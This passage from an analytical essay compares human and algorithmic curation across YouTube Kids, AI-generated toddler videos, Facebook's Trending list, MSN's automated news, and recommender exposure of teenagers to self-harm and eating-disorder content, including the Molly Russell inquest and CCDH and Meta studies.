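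The collections and the search setting work with whole channels, so a person doesn't necessarily watch every video, and a trusted channel can presumably add a new episode without another check. That risk is reasonable with Sesame Workshop, which has a reputation to lose. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), a later study that builds on the same labels, also moved from judging videos to judging channels, and counted a channel as suitable only if all its labelled videos were.

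It isn't clear how many children these settings protected. Today's Parent reported that more than 11 million families used the app every week in 2018, but that figure includes all families, whatever settings they used. Parents had to change the settings themselves, so those who did were probably already paying close attention. A comparison of what children saw in each setting would have been valuable, but only YouTube had the records to make one.

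### AI-generated videos for toddlers

Generative AI has since made children's videos much cheaper to produce. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) relayed an example from the Spanish newspaper El País in *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知*. In a road-safety cartoon, one of two children crossing a street turns into a balloon and floats away. The account behind the cartoon opened in April 2025 and posted more than 4,000 videos in a little over a year, about ten a day.

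In February 2026, the New York Times published *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children. The review found that the recommender promoted bizarre and often nonsensical AI-generated videos from channels that claimed to teach toddlers. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg.

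For *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026), which The Star reprinted under licence, reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel over several weeks. They then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts that YouTube recommended, which are brief clips in an endless feed. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40 per cent of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated images. A single session doesn't establish the usual share.

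The reporters inspected each video by hand. Some clips carried YouTube's label for "altered or synthetic content", and others had visual errors that revealed they were synthetic. Because some were good enough to fool a casual viewer, the reporters also used an AI detector. Detectors make mistakes too, so the result can hardly support a claim stronger than "appeared to contain".

The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube suspended all five from its Partner Program, so they could no longer earn advertising revenue or appear on YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos that the reporters had found in the app. A spokesman, Boot Bullwinkle, said that YouTube required creators to disclose AI use in content that viewers could mistake for real people, places or events. The reporters found that creators often didn't do so, and the rule doesn't cover animated videos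 for children.

Fortune (2026) later wrote that the newspaper had found such videos "embedded throughout YouTube Kids". The three examples don't support so broad a claim, because the reporters mainly tested Shorts. The examples show that the app's filters had let some AI clips through, but not how many.

In April, 135 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, and dozens of individual experts signed a letter asking YouTube and Google to act against AI "slop", or mass-produced AI material of poor quality, according to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026). By June, YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to spot slop, as Constantin reported in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026). Creators may still post AI videos but may not always be paid for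 them, according to McClure's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (2026).

The campaign also affected people who had made their videos by hand. *YouTubeov udar na AI slop donio kolateralne žrtve*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine *Bug*, reports that this happened to Kurzgesagt, an educational channel known for its careful animation. YouTube's software misclassified one of its videos as AI slop and recommended it less. Viewers who were offered the video clicked as often as usual and liked it, yet it had the channel's worst result in about ten years. Kurzgesagt found out why through its contacts at YouTube, which a small channel might not have.

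### Whether a classifier can learn what suits a three-year-old

Whether a video was made with AI is a poor guide to its quality. The disturbing cartoons of 2017 were made without it. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), a researcher who studies toddlers' viewing said that "vacuous and mesmerizing" computer-made cartoons had existed long before the present wave. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos for children full-time, told the New York Times that television and other channels also rely heavily on visual effects. She has a point, since a rule against AI would exclude any good lessons she made while still allowing bad hand-drawn ones.

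A better classifier would have to detect quality directly. Experts told the newspaper that young children learn most from a clear story with characters they can grow attached to and scenes that relate to their own lives. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, an American programme made with advice from child development experts, tells two short stories per episode, repeats the theme of each in a song, and leaves long pauses for the child to answer.

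Software could measure some of this, such as the length of the pauses or the number of cuts per minute. *The New Way to Measure What Children Learn on YouTube Kids* (Kumar, 2026) presents a model that identifies academically strong videos in the app. But each measurement is again a proxy and can be misleading. For example, a count of repeated phrases can't distinguish a song about brushing teeth from a hypnotic loop. The experts said that intentional repetition helps children remember, while YouTube's quality principles allow the company to withhold money from videos that are "highly repetitive", as the newsletter writer carlaeng notes in *5 kinds of kids slop*.

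The uploaders would also adapt. 张 describes accounts that try different covers and characters and keep the ones that the recommender promotes. If YouTube started promoting videos with long pauses, uploaders would soon add long pauses to their AI videos. Word filters can also be evaded, even on accounts for older children. NDTV's *153 Songs In 30 Days* (2026) tested a supervised account set for children over nine on the main YouTube site. YouTube blocked a search for "adult songs", but a search for "non-veg songs", an Indian euphemism, returned sexually explicit songs.

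A classifier learns from labels that people assign. Papadamou and colleagues measured how far their labellers agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.57 for all labellers and 0.68 for the two researchers, who had the most practice. It fell to 0.06 on the videos where the classifier had confused "disturbing" with "restricted", so people could hardly tell these apart either. A classifier can't learn a distinction that its labellers don't agree on. This distinction doesn't matter for a children's app, however, because both kinds of video should be kept out. People agree much more about the extremes, and a classifier trained on those can be useful.

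The 2019 classifier is also old, and it didn't analyze whole stories. Newer models can process pictures, speech and text together, and a good one would probably detect that a video shows Peppa Pig killing her father. So the failures of 2017 don't prove that software can't judge meaning. It is still difficult to judge the many videos that contain nothing objectionable but offer a child nothing of value, because someone has to decide how good a video needs to be.

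### What approval by people costs

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's media, points out in Michigan Medicine's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* that people can't review everything a platform of YouTube's size suggests to children. But a library for toddlers can be much smaller. One person could watch 10,000 ten-minute videos from start to finish in about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. A child who watched for an hour a day would need four and a half years to get through them. The same approval would serve every family that used the library.

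Freshness matters less on YouTube Kids than on a newspaper's front page. A good cartoon about brushing teeth will still be good next year, and many three-year-olds would rather see a favourite episode again than a new one. Slow updates to the collections mainly hurt new producers, who have to wait until somebody notices them.

The loss of range is more serious. Well-known partners are likely to choose work that resembles their own, and the first ones YouTube named, Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids, are both American. A family that wants songs in a less common language, or a boy who loves car washes, may find little in such collections. The boy's parents could add car wash videos through the setting for approved content, but they would then have to do the editor's work of selecting them.

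Many parents don't have time to check videos themselves, or don't know what to look for. Papadamou and colleagues found that the disturbing videos often had innocent thumbnails, so a parent who judges videos by their thumbnails can approve disturbing ones, just as the software can. Allison Sims, whose two-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts while her mother made dinner, told the New York Times that she wouldn't know how to spot AI videos unless they were very obvious. She deleted YouTube from the iPad after finding several disturbing clips in her daughter's viewing history.

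## Facebook and Microsoft after they replaced news editors with software

YouTube Kids started with software and added people, whereas Facebook in 2016 and Microsoft in 2020 dismissed the people who had been checking and editing what appeared on their news services. Embarrassing mistakes soon followed at both companies. These cases don't prove that the editors had been doing a good job, because nobody counted the mistakes while they were there, and former colleagues had accused Facebook's team of political bias a few months before its editors lost their jobs.

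### Facebook's Trending list with editors

Facebook launched Trending in January 2014 as a short list of popular topics in the upper right corner of its website, separate from the main feed. Facebook (2016) described how the list worked in a letter to Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Software queued subjects that many more people were posting about than shortly before. From mid-2014 it also scanned the headlines of news sites. Contractors hired through the consulting firm Accenture then reviewed the queue.

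A sudden rise in posts is a poor test of news, because posts about routine events also surge, such as those tagged "#lunch" every day around noon. Osofsky wrote in *Information About Trending Topics* that reviewers rejected about 40 per cent of topics, mostly random words and duplicates. Facebook later told Thune that reviewers set aside about half of all topics at some point. Reviewers could set a topic aside if it had no particular event behind it, another topic already covered the event, nothing new had happened for two days, there were too few sources, or it came from an unreliable or satirical site. The topic could return to the queue within a day if people were still discussing it.

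Reviewers also corrected topic names. When a towelette from the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 turned up on an Australian beach, the software proposed "Western Australia" as the topic, and reviewers changed it to the flight. They then wrote a short description, using only information reported by at least three outlets on a list of more than a thousand. If a story led the coverage of five out of ten major outlets, reviewers could mark it as national news, which made it slightly more likely to appear. They also had a stronger setting for exceptional events, which they had used only for the terror attacks in Paris and Brussels. Another algorithm then chose which of the approved topics to show each user.

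The contractors therefore had much less freedom than a newspaper editor. They worked mainly with what the software suggested, and they didn't decide which topics each user saw.

But the reviewers could make up for one serious weakness in the software. Software that looks for increases may drop a subject while it is still popular. If posts about a subject jump from 1,000 an hour to 50,000 and stay there for a week, for example, the third day shows no increase over the second. Facebook told Thune that reviewers had added "Ferguson" by hand to compensate for an error of this kind, after the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Quartz's *Leaked documents show Facebook’s trending stories are often hand-picked by humans* cited a Guardian report that Facebook had moved away from a purely algorithmic list that year, after critics complained that it showed too little of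 the unrest there.

### The accusation of political bias

On 9 May 2016, the technology site Gizmodo published claims by anonymous former curators that the team had kept conservative stories off the list. Gizmodo reported that the team did this routinely, even when the stories were popular on Facebook, according to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*. The former curators also said they were told to insert stories that were not trending, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm*. The stories reportedly kept off the list included ones about the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and Rand Paul, the Conservative Political Action Conference, and Lois Lerner, a former official at the American tax agency.

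The charge was serious because Trending looked like a measurement of what Facebook's users were discussing, so readers had no reason to suspect that somebody's politics had affected it. Newspaper readers, by contrast, know that people choose the front page, and they can allow for the paper's politics. The terms in the team's software, "blacklisting" for setting a topic aside and "injection" for replacing one, made the charge sound worse.

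Facebook interviewed every current reviewer and some former ones, and examined more than 600 decisions about subjects the press had named. It found that reviewers had accepted Ted Cruz as a topic more than 160 times and Rand Paul 50 times. It also analysed more than 3,000 decisions from the previous 90 days, classifying topics by the declared politics of the people who posted about them. It found that reviewers had accepted, boosted and set aside liberal and conservative topics at almost the same rates.

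One of the disputed cases supports the opposite conclusion. In April 2015, the software proposed Steven Crowder, a comedian who had posted a hidden-camera video in which he tried to buy a cake for a same-sex wedding from a Muslim-owned bakery, as a topic. The topic never made the list. A reviewer had recommended it to colleagues in an internal message as "news we need", but had held it back partly because an article said the video was months old.

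This evidence makes a general ban on conservative subjects very unlikely, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that some curators left out some stories. Facebook reported how often reviewers had accepted Cruz, but not how often they had rejected him. The analysis covered 90 days beginning in late February 2016, so it excluded 2014 and 2015, and Facebook could not reconstruct reliable logs from before December 2014. The reviewers it interviewed said they knew of no ideological bias, but current staff could lose their jobs for breaking the guidelines, so they had little reason to confess. Facebook was also investigating itself, and acknowledged that it couldn't rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

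The accusers were anonymous, and other former members of the team disputed their claim of bias, according to Gadgets 360's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*, a reprint of a Washington Post article.

The best evidence of a tilt is a rule that, until July 2015, stopped reviewers from accepting a topic unless the first 12 posts about it included one from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook admitted that this may have delayed or kept out topics that the major news organisations were not covering. If a story about Lerner began on a few small conservative sites and the large newspapers ignored it, even a reviewer with no political motive would have held it back, and after two days without developments it would have been too old to accept. To a conservative reader who had seen the story elsewhere, this would have looked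 like suppression. The rule would also have kept out many false rumours, which tend to start on small sites too.

Thune thanked Facebook for acknowledging the relevant facts and said that his goal was transparency, not regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions*. Facebook decided to give its reviewers less discretion. In *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*, Stretch (2016) announced that reviewers would stop using lists of news outlets to confirm topics or judge their importance. According to a footnote, they would also stop assessing whether a website was unreliable, because this gave them more discretion than Facebook had intended. Facebook had found no explicit political bias in these assessments, and it would soon need the check it was removing.

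### The dismissals and the story about Megyn Kelly

On Friday 26 August 2016, the Trending editors learned at 4 pm that they had lost their jobs and had to leave the building by 5 pm. Early reports put their number at 15 to 18. Quartz's *After replacing human editors with an algorithm* later corrected this to 26, including 19 curators and seven copy editors.

Facebook explained in its *Search FYI* announcement that writing descriptions by hand made it hard to offer Trending to more people around the world. It said it had always wanted to automate the work, and was doing so sooner because of feedback it had received that year. Software would pick an article for each topic and display an excerpt. People would still confirm that a topic concerned a real event, but Facebook gave this job to a team chosen for its operational and technical skills.

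By Sunday, the list included a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. The article had more than 200,000 likes on Facebook, and the topic stayed on the list until about 9.30 on Monday morning, New York time.

A person had approved the topic, although many reports blamed the algorithm. Facebook said its team had accepted it over the weekend because there were enough relevant articles and posts, according to Engadget's *Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics* (2016). The company also told CBS News that the staff had mistaken the story for a legitimate one, according to Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016).

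The new instructions made that mistake easy. According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, the team had to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. The Kelly article, on a site called Ending the Fed, was little more than a long quotation from a second site, which had taken the story from a third. That made three articles, but they all traced back to one speculative blog post, whose only news source was a Vanity Fair piece about Kelly's contract.

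The dismissed editors had instructions to check topics against Google News and other news sources. An editor who did so that weekend would have found no major outlet reporting that one of the best-known presenters on American television had lost her job. The editor could still have kept the topic, because the contract dispute was real. The old team could reject the article the software picked if it was biased, irrelevant or clickbait, and could write an accurate description. The new team didn't check individual articles.

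Another topic that week was "#McChicken", which led to stories about a video of a man using a McDonald's sandwich in a sex act. Facebook replied that the topic didn't break its content policy and that any trending topic about a real event could appear. Showing the topic was consistent with that rule, but an editor might agree that the video was real and popular and still decide that it didn't belong beside the day's news, where people would see it without looking for it.

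Facebook changed the list again in January 2017, as Cathcart (2017), in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*, described. The three versions differed in several ways:

| | With editors | From August 2016 | From January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How software found topics | Rise in posts and, until the 2016 reforms, news headlines | Many mentions and a sharp rise | Number of publishers covering a topic, and engagement with their articles |
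| What people checked | Real event, and agreement with other news sources | Real event, judged mainly by the number of articles or posts | Real event |
| Text with the topic | Description written by staff | Excerpt chosen by software | Publisher's headline chosen by software |
| Who saw which topics | Different list for each user | Different list for each user | Same list for everyone in a region |

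Editors had looked for other outlets that confirmed a story, and the 2017 version automated part of this work by counting the publishers that covered it. This would stop a popular hoax from becoming a topic if only one site published it. But the count didn't distinguish sites that copied one another from outlets that did their own reporting, so the Kelly story might still have become a topic. Facebook also stopped personalising the topics, so that people wouldn't miss important ones. Newspapers have one front page for all their readers for much the same reason.

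### What the Washington Post counted

After the Kelly story, the Washington Post checked whether it was an isolated accident. Its staff recorded every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during working hours on workdays from 31 August to 22 September 2016. They checked hourly, according to Ingram's *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (2016). They found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate", or about one every two workdays.

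On 8 September, the list included an article about the new iPhone's magical powers from a satirical site with "fakingnews" in its address. The next day, two days before the fifteenth anniversary of the 11 September attacks, it included a tabloid claim that the attacks were a controlled demolition. Facebook removed that topic as "a temporary step", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's news algorithm promotes 9/11 'truther' article*. Less than a week later, the list included a story from SportsPickle, another well-known satirical site, about the Buffalo Bills football team.

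An editor could have stopped the iPhone article just by reading the site's name, and most American sports journalists would probably have recognised SportsPickle. The old guidelines let reviewers set aside a topic from an unreliable or satirical source. When Facebook decided in May to stop judging reliability, it called such cases rare, so it may have believed it was giving up very little.

The newspaper warned that its results weren't conclusive. Four accounts could not capture all the personalised lists, and nobody was recording at night or at weekends, so the true number of false stories was probably higher. A bigger problem is that there is no comparable count from the period with editors. The article also doesn't give the total number of stories recorded, so the eight false stories can't be converted into an error rate. The count shows that false stories kept appearing after the change,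 but not how much the change increased them.

Even a count from the previous year would not have isolated the effect of losing the editors, because Facebook changed the staff and the instructions together. The dismissed editors might also have approved the Kelly story if they had been told to accept anything with three articles. The Washington Post largely blamed the guidelines. Its best indirect evidence for the value of human checks came from Signal, a Facebook product that showed topics before and after approval. The unapproved list was a jumble of place names, sports teams and conspiracy theories. But the reporters also found the approved list too long and couldn't see why its topics mattered, so the reviewers can't have been doing everything an editor would.

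A former member of the Trending team, who knew the system well but had an obvious reason to think the company had made a mistake, called the hoaxes "beyond predictable". Newspapers also benefit from the idea that news needs editors. But the evidence that individual false stories appeared doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Facebook admitted to the two most notorious ones.

### The end of Trending

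Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, explained that people had found the list less and less useful, and that it accounted for under 1.5 per cent of clicks to news publishers. Facebook had said it automated the list to expand it worldwide, but almost two years later Trending was available in only five countries, so the company had accepted the errors without getting much of the promised benefit.

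Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) suggested that low use was not the only reason for the closure, given how much controversy the list had caused. An accusation of bias had badly hurt Facebook while editors worked on the list, and so had hoaxes after software replaced them. One feature that Facebook was testing as a replacement let 80 publishers mark their own posts as breaking news, which returned to newsrooms both the decision about what was urgent and the responsibility for mistakes.

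### Microsoft's news portal

MSN, Microsoft's news portal, had been moving away from original reporting since 2014. It paid other news organisations to republish their articles, which made it easier to replace editors with algorithms, as The Seattle Times (2020) pointed out. In May 2020, Microsoft told about 50 contractors in the United States that it would not need them after 30 June. Engadget's *Microsoft cuts dozens of staff as it shifts to AI* puts the number in Britain at 27. The contractors had chosen, edited and arranged stories for the site. Microsoft kept its full-time news staff at first, but six weeks later it cut dozens of them too, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft cuts MSN news staffers in move toward AI editors* (2020).

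The first well-known mistake came in June 2020, before the contractors had left. MSN republished a story about the singer Jade Thirlwall's experiences of racism and illustrated it with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of her band, Little Mix. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, reprinted from the Guardian, reported that Microsoft's software had chosen the picture.

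The mistake certainly happened, since Thirlwall complained about it publicly and Microsoft said it had replaced "the incorrect image". The evidence that software made it is less direct, because the Guardian relied on unnamed sources at the company at a time when MSN staff were about to lose their jobs to that software. In its published reply, Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied their account. In the same article, the Guardian reported that Microsoft had decided to fire "hundreds" of journalists, far more than the 77 or so contractors in other reports.

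A picture editor would normally compare the name in the photograph's caption with the name in the story, which takes a few seconds, though people still make mistakes. Thirlwall said she and Pinnock were mixed up so often that it had become a running joke, and she first assumed that ignorant journalists were responsible. But an editor who had read the article would have had a particular reason to check twice, because confusing two singers, a small error in a concert review, is insulting in a story about racism.

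The people still working at MSN could do little to correct the software. They couldn't stop it from selecting stories from other sites. They could only delete those stories afterwards, and they had been warned that the software might publish a deleted story again.

The stories that staff deleted complicate the comparison, however. The software had selected coverage of its own mistake with the photograph as likely to interest MSN's readers, and staff removed that coverage. They were also told to delete the Guardian's article if it appeared. The coverage was newsworthy, and the editors were protecting their employer by removing it. This is a clearer example of human suppression than anything Facebook found in its inquiry.

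### A poll beside a report of a death

In October 2023, Microsoft republished a Guardian article about the death of Lilie James, a water polo coach. An automatically generated poll beside the article, labelled "insights by AI", asked readers to vote on how she had died. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 612* records the public backlash.

The fault came from putting the poll and the article together, as with YouTube's lists of home videos. The article was accurate and in the right place, and a poll can be harmless beside a report on a football transfer. An editor who saw the page would have removed the poll at once, because it turned a young woman's death into a guessing game that her family might see. Microsoft could have prevented this without an editor on every page. A business rule against polls on articles about deaths would probably have been enough, since software can recognise most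 such articles, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

It would be unfair to blame this error directly on the 2020 dismissals, because the poll appeared three years later and there is no evidence that the former contractors would have checked such additions. One of them, quoted by Gizmodo, said they had worked under "very strict editorial guidelines" meant to keep violent or inappropriate material off the front page. They might also have missed a poll added to an article further inside the site.

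Many readers blamed the Guardian and the article's reporter, though neither had anything to do with the poll. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian Media Group, complained to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll had distressed James's family and caused the newspaper and the journalist "significant reputational damage", according to Search Engine Land. Microsoft turned off such polls and revised its policies on AI content.

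## Self-harm and eating-disorder content recommended to teenagers

Microsoft's poll appeared on a public page, where any reader could see it and complain, but a personal feed usually has only one reader. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017, and her family needed almost five years to establish what Instagram and Pinterest had been showing her.

Evidence at the inquest into Molly Russell's death, which ended in September 2022, covered her last six months on Instagram. In that time she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts, of which 2,100, or about 13 per cent, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, an average of eleven or twelve a day. These figures exclude posts she only looked at, and they don't separate posts Instagram recommended from posts by accounts she followed.

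### What the coroner found

David Babbs, of the campaign group Clean Up the Internet, writes that the companies resisted handing over the information, and that companies had avoided disclosure altogether in some earlier inquests. He argues that the coroner might not have been able to reach his conclusion without the information.

A coroner in England establishes how someone died but cannot decide whether anyone is legally liable. The Independent reported that Andrew Walker, the senior coroner in this case, found that algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods", in which Molly viewed a succession of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He thought these periods were likely to have had a negative effect on her. According to the Good Law Project, a campaign organisation, he considered it unsafe to record the death as suicide and concluded instead that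 she had died by harming herself while ill with depression and affected by what she had seen online.

Walker also found it likely that the material had contributed to Russell's death "in a more than minimal way", a legal test that sets a fairly low bar. The finding doesn't mean that the posts were the main cause, and Walker named Russell's depression in the same sentence. In a statement published by their solicitors, Leigh Day, as *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, her family said that tech platforms had now been "formally held responsible for the death of a child", which goes further than an inquest can.

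Elizabeth Lagone, a Meta executive, told the inquest she believed it had been safe for Molly to view posts that her family said encouraged suicide. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it, and the family later praised Pinterest for engaging sincerely with the inquest.

Lagone's position is easier to defend for a single post than for many seen together. Someone who writes about feeling hopeless may be asking for help, and deleting the post could leave that person more alone. Walker was considering 2,100 posts and the periods when one girl received such material in quick succession.

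On 13 October 2022, the coroner in the Molly Russell case sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He advised the government to consider an independent regulator for online platforms and laws to protect children from harmful content, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). LBC's *Molly Russell death* (2022) reported that he also suggested separate platforms for adults and children and a review of the algorithms that choose content. He was worried that parents could not see what their children were viewing, according to Computing's *Molly Russell coroner calls for separate social media platforms*.

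These recommendations were not binding, but the law required each recipient to say what it would do or explain why it would do nothing. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) lists the responses from the government and all four companies. Molly's father, Ian Russell, urged the companies not to wait for legislation.

Separate platforms would keep adult material away from children but might not prevent binge periods. A platform open only to teenagers could still recommend other teenagers' unhappy posts to an unhappy girl because she stays on them longest. Giving parents access might have revealed the pattern in Molly's feed, which nobody else could notice. Such access could also discourage a 14-year-old from reading about something she isn't ready to discuss at home.

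### Why the number of posts matters

YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* says that a video about recovery can make some viewers feel less alone but may be "triggering for others". A label on the video can't determine which effect it will have, because that depends on who is watching, how they feel and how much similar material they have already seen. Recommendations therefore need a limit on how much of this material a viewer is shown, and the right limit differs from person to person.

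A recommender that ranks by engagement tends to show people more of what they keep looking at, because it treats continued viewing as success. In a made-up example, 3 per cent of the posts in a girl's feed are about sadness. After a bad week at school, she starts to linger on them, and each day the software doubles the odds that the next post will be a sad one. Their share of the feed rises to 6 per cent after one day, 11 after two, 20 after three, 33 after four and 50 after five. Real recommenders have rules for variety that would slow this down. Most people also get bored, so the danger is greatest for those who keep looking.

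The software can't detect whether the girl lingers because the posts comfort her, she recognises herself in them or she can't look away. Blocking or reporting the posts would lower their scores, but she has little reason to do either if she feels they describe her own life.

Facebook's staff had identified this risk long before the inquest ended. According to a newspaper article in the hearing papers of the US House of Representatives (2021), they warned in internal research from March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm chooses the photos and videos, could send users deep into content that can be harmful.

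An editor of a magazine for teenagers could print one good article about recovery with a helpline number, then leave the subject alone for some months, which would limit how much of it each reader saw in the magazine. But the editor wouldn't know which readers were depressed or what else they had been reading, and human-edited magazines published plenty of diets and very thin models long before Instagram existed. A recommender has one advantage, since it has a record of what each user has watched and could count how many posts on a subject it has already shown them.

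According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), YouTube accepts that some videos are harmless on their own but "could be problematic for some teens if viewed in repetition". YouTube says that since 2023 it has limited repeated recommendations to American teenagers of videos that compare physical features or idealise certain body weights. The European Commission raised a similar concern in its preliminary findings on TikTok, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

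### Tests with accounts posing as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter rules for platforms, has repeatedly set up accounts for invented teenagers and recorded what recommenders showed them. This method avoids exposing real children and lets the researchers see everything the accounts receive, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers do with the accounts.

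The Star's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022) described an early test with accounts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The researchers "liked" videos about self-harm and eating disorders to see how TikTok would respond. Such a test shows how TikTok treats users who show interest in these videos, but not how often an average teenager comes across them.

The 2024 YouTube test used an account registered to a 13-year-old girl in the United States. The researchers searched for terms related to eating disorders and picked 100 videos they judged harmful. They opened each from the girl's account, noted the top ten videos in the "Up Next" panel, and cleared the account's history before opening the next. This gave them 1,000 recommendations, and at least two researchers agreed on the category of each.

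They classed 344 of the 1,000 recommendations as harmful eating-disorder content that broke YouTube's rules. Another 294 concerned eating disorders or weight loss but did not meet that definition, and the remaining 362 were unrelated. Across all categories, 50 recommendations contained material about self-harm or suicide.

The widely quoted figure of one in three therefore describes what YouTube offered beside a video that was already harmful, not a 13-year-old's recommendations as a whole. The researchers didn't test the home page or Shorts, or repeat the test with an adult's account, so the results can't show whether YouTube gave the girl any extra protection. They also cleared the history each time, so they couldn't observe how recommendations build up over days. Each test followed the recommendations for only one step, although CCDH called the result a "rabbit hole".

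The finding still reflects badly on YouTube. A user who opens a harmful video may have stumbled on it, so that is a good time to recommend videos about something else or offer help. YouTube knew only that the viewer was a 13-year-old girl and which video she had opened, but that should have been enough to avoid recommending rule-breaking videos on the same topic.

If the researchers classed the 344 videos correctly, YouTube's rules for single videos already banned them, so it could have acted on them without considering how many a teenager had watched. CCDH reported 100 of the harmful videos through YouTube's tools. Two weeks later, YouTube had removed 17, restricted one to adults and added a panel with crisis resources to another. It had done nothing about the other 81. CCDH made the judgement itself, so some of these may have been borderline, but it is unlikely that most were. Limiting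 repeated recommendations would matter more for the 294 videos that a reviewer might reasonably leave online.

CCDH also reported that the harmful videos averaged 388,000 views. A few popular videos can account for most of such an average, and the report's examples range from 233 views to more than 600,000. CCDH attributed these views to the algorithm, but the counts don't show how viewers found the videos, as with the home videos of 2019.

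CCDH's *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, published in July 2026, reports a new test in which one in nine of YouTube's recommendations to young girls contained harmful eating-disorder content, down about two-thirds from 344 in 1,000. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) adds that CCDH used accounts in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and that crisis-resource panels didn't appear consistently where viewers most needed them.

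CCDH linked the improvement to new laws in Britain and the EU. The laws may well have helped, but the comparison can't prove it, because the 2024 figure comes from an American account, the new test covered three regions, and the US has no equivalent federal law. Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* (2026) notes that YouTube was already acting against such videos when the first study was done. Whatever the reason, a fall of this size strongly suggests that a recommender of YouTube's scale can do much better than it did in 2024.

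CCDH has since tested TikTok with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. CCDH's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page, states that one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own policies by the second hour. When the researchers simulated growing anxiety about appearance, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations related to suicide and self-harm. This is what one would expect if the software recommends more harmful content to distressed users. But the page doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from one post to 19 or from 50 to 950.

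### What Meta's researchers saw in real feeds

Meta, unlike CCDH, can look at the feeds of real teenagers. *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, October 2025) revealed an internal study that did so. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about whether Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies. They then sampled the posts these teenagers had seen over three months.

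The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent content", their term for posts that display or judge people's bodies as well as posts about disordered eating. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries the Reuters text, reports that for the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, such posts made up 10.5 per cent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for the others.

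Content that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27 per cent of what the same 223 teenagers saw, almost twice the share for the other teenagers, according to 段's summary of the Reuters report for the Taiwanese site Anue.

Instagram's rules allowed the eating-disorder-adjacent posts. The Oman Observer reported that Instagram had exposed vulnerable teenagers to "high doses" of content that Meta's own advisers wanted to limit. According to tech360.tv, Meta's existing screening tools had failed to detect 98.5 per cent of the sensitive content. Tools that look for rule-breaking would be expected to miss posts that break no rule, so Meta would have needed a different classifier to count a teenager's exposure and limit it.

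Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta was working to bring what teenagers see into line with the PG-13 film rating. A film rating sets one standard for a whole age group, so following it could reduce the number of such posts for all teenagers but wouldn't treat the 223 any differently from the rest.

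### Whether the feeds cause the distress

Meta's researchers wrote that their results showed only an association, and that some of the teenagers might have been looking for this content. Teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies may linger on posts about bodies, which then become more common in their feeds. The posts may also make them feel worse. Or something outside Instagram, such as a new diet or bullying at school, could cause both unhappiness and an interest in such posts. All three explanations probably apply to some teenagers, and the researchers can't distinguish between them by surveying teenagers and then examining the posts they saw over the next three months.

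Company research has been open to overinterpretation before. When Facebook published slides from its earlier work on teenage girls and Instagram, it added a note that the results reflected participants' own perceptions and couldn't support causal claims about mental health. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is correct, because people are often wrong about why they feel bad.

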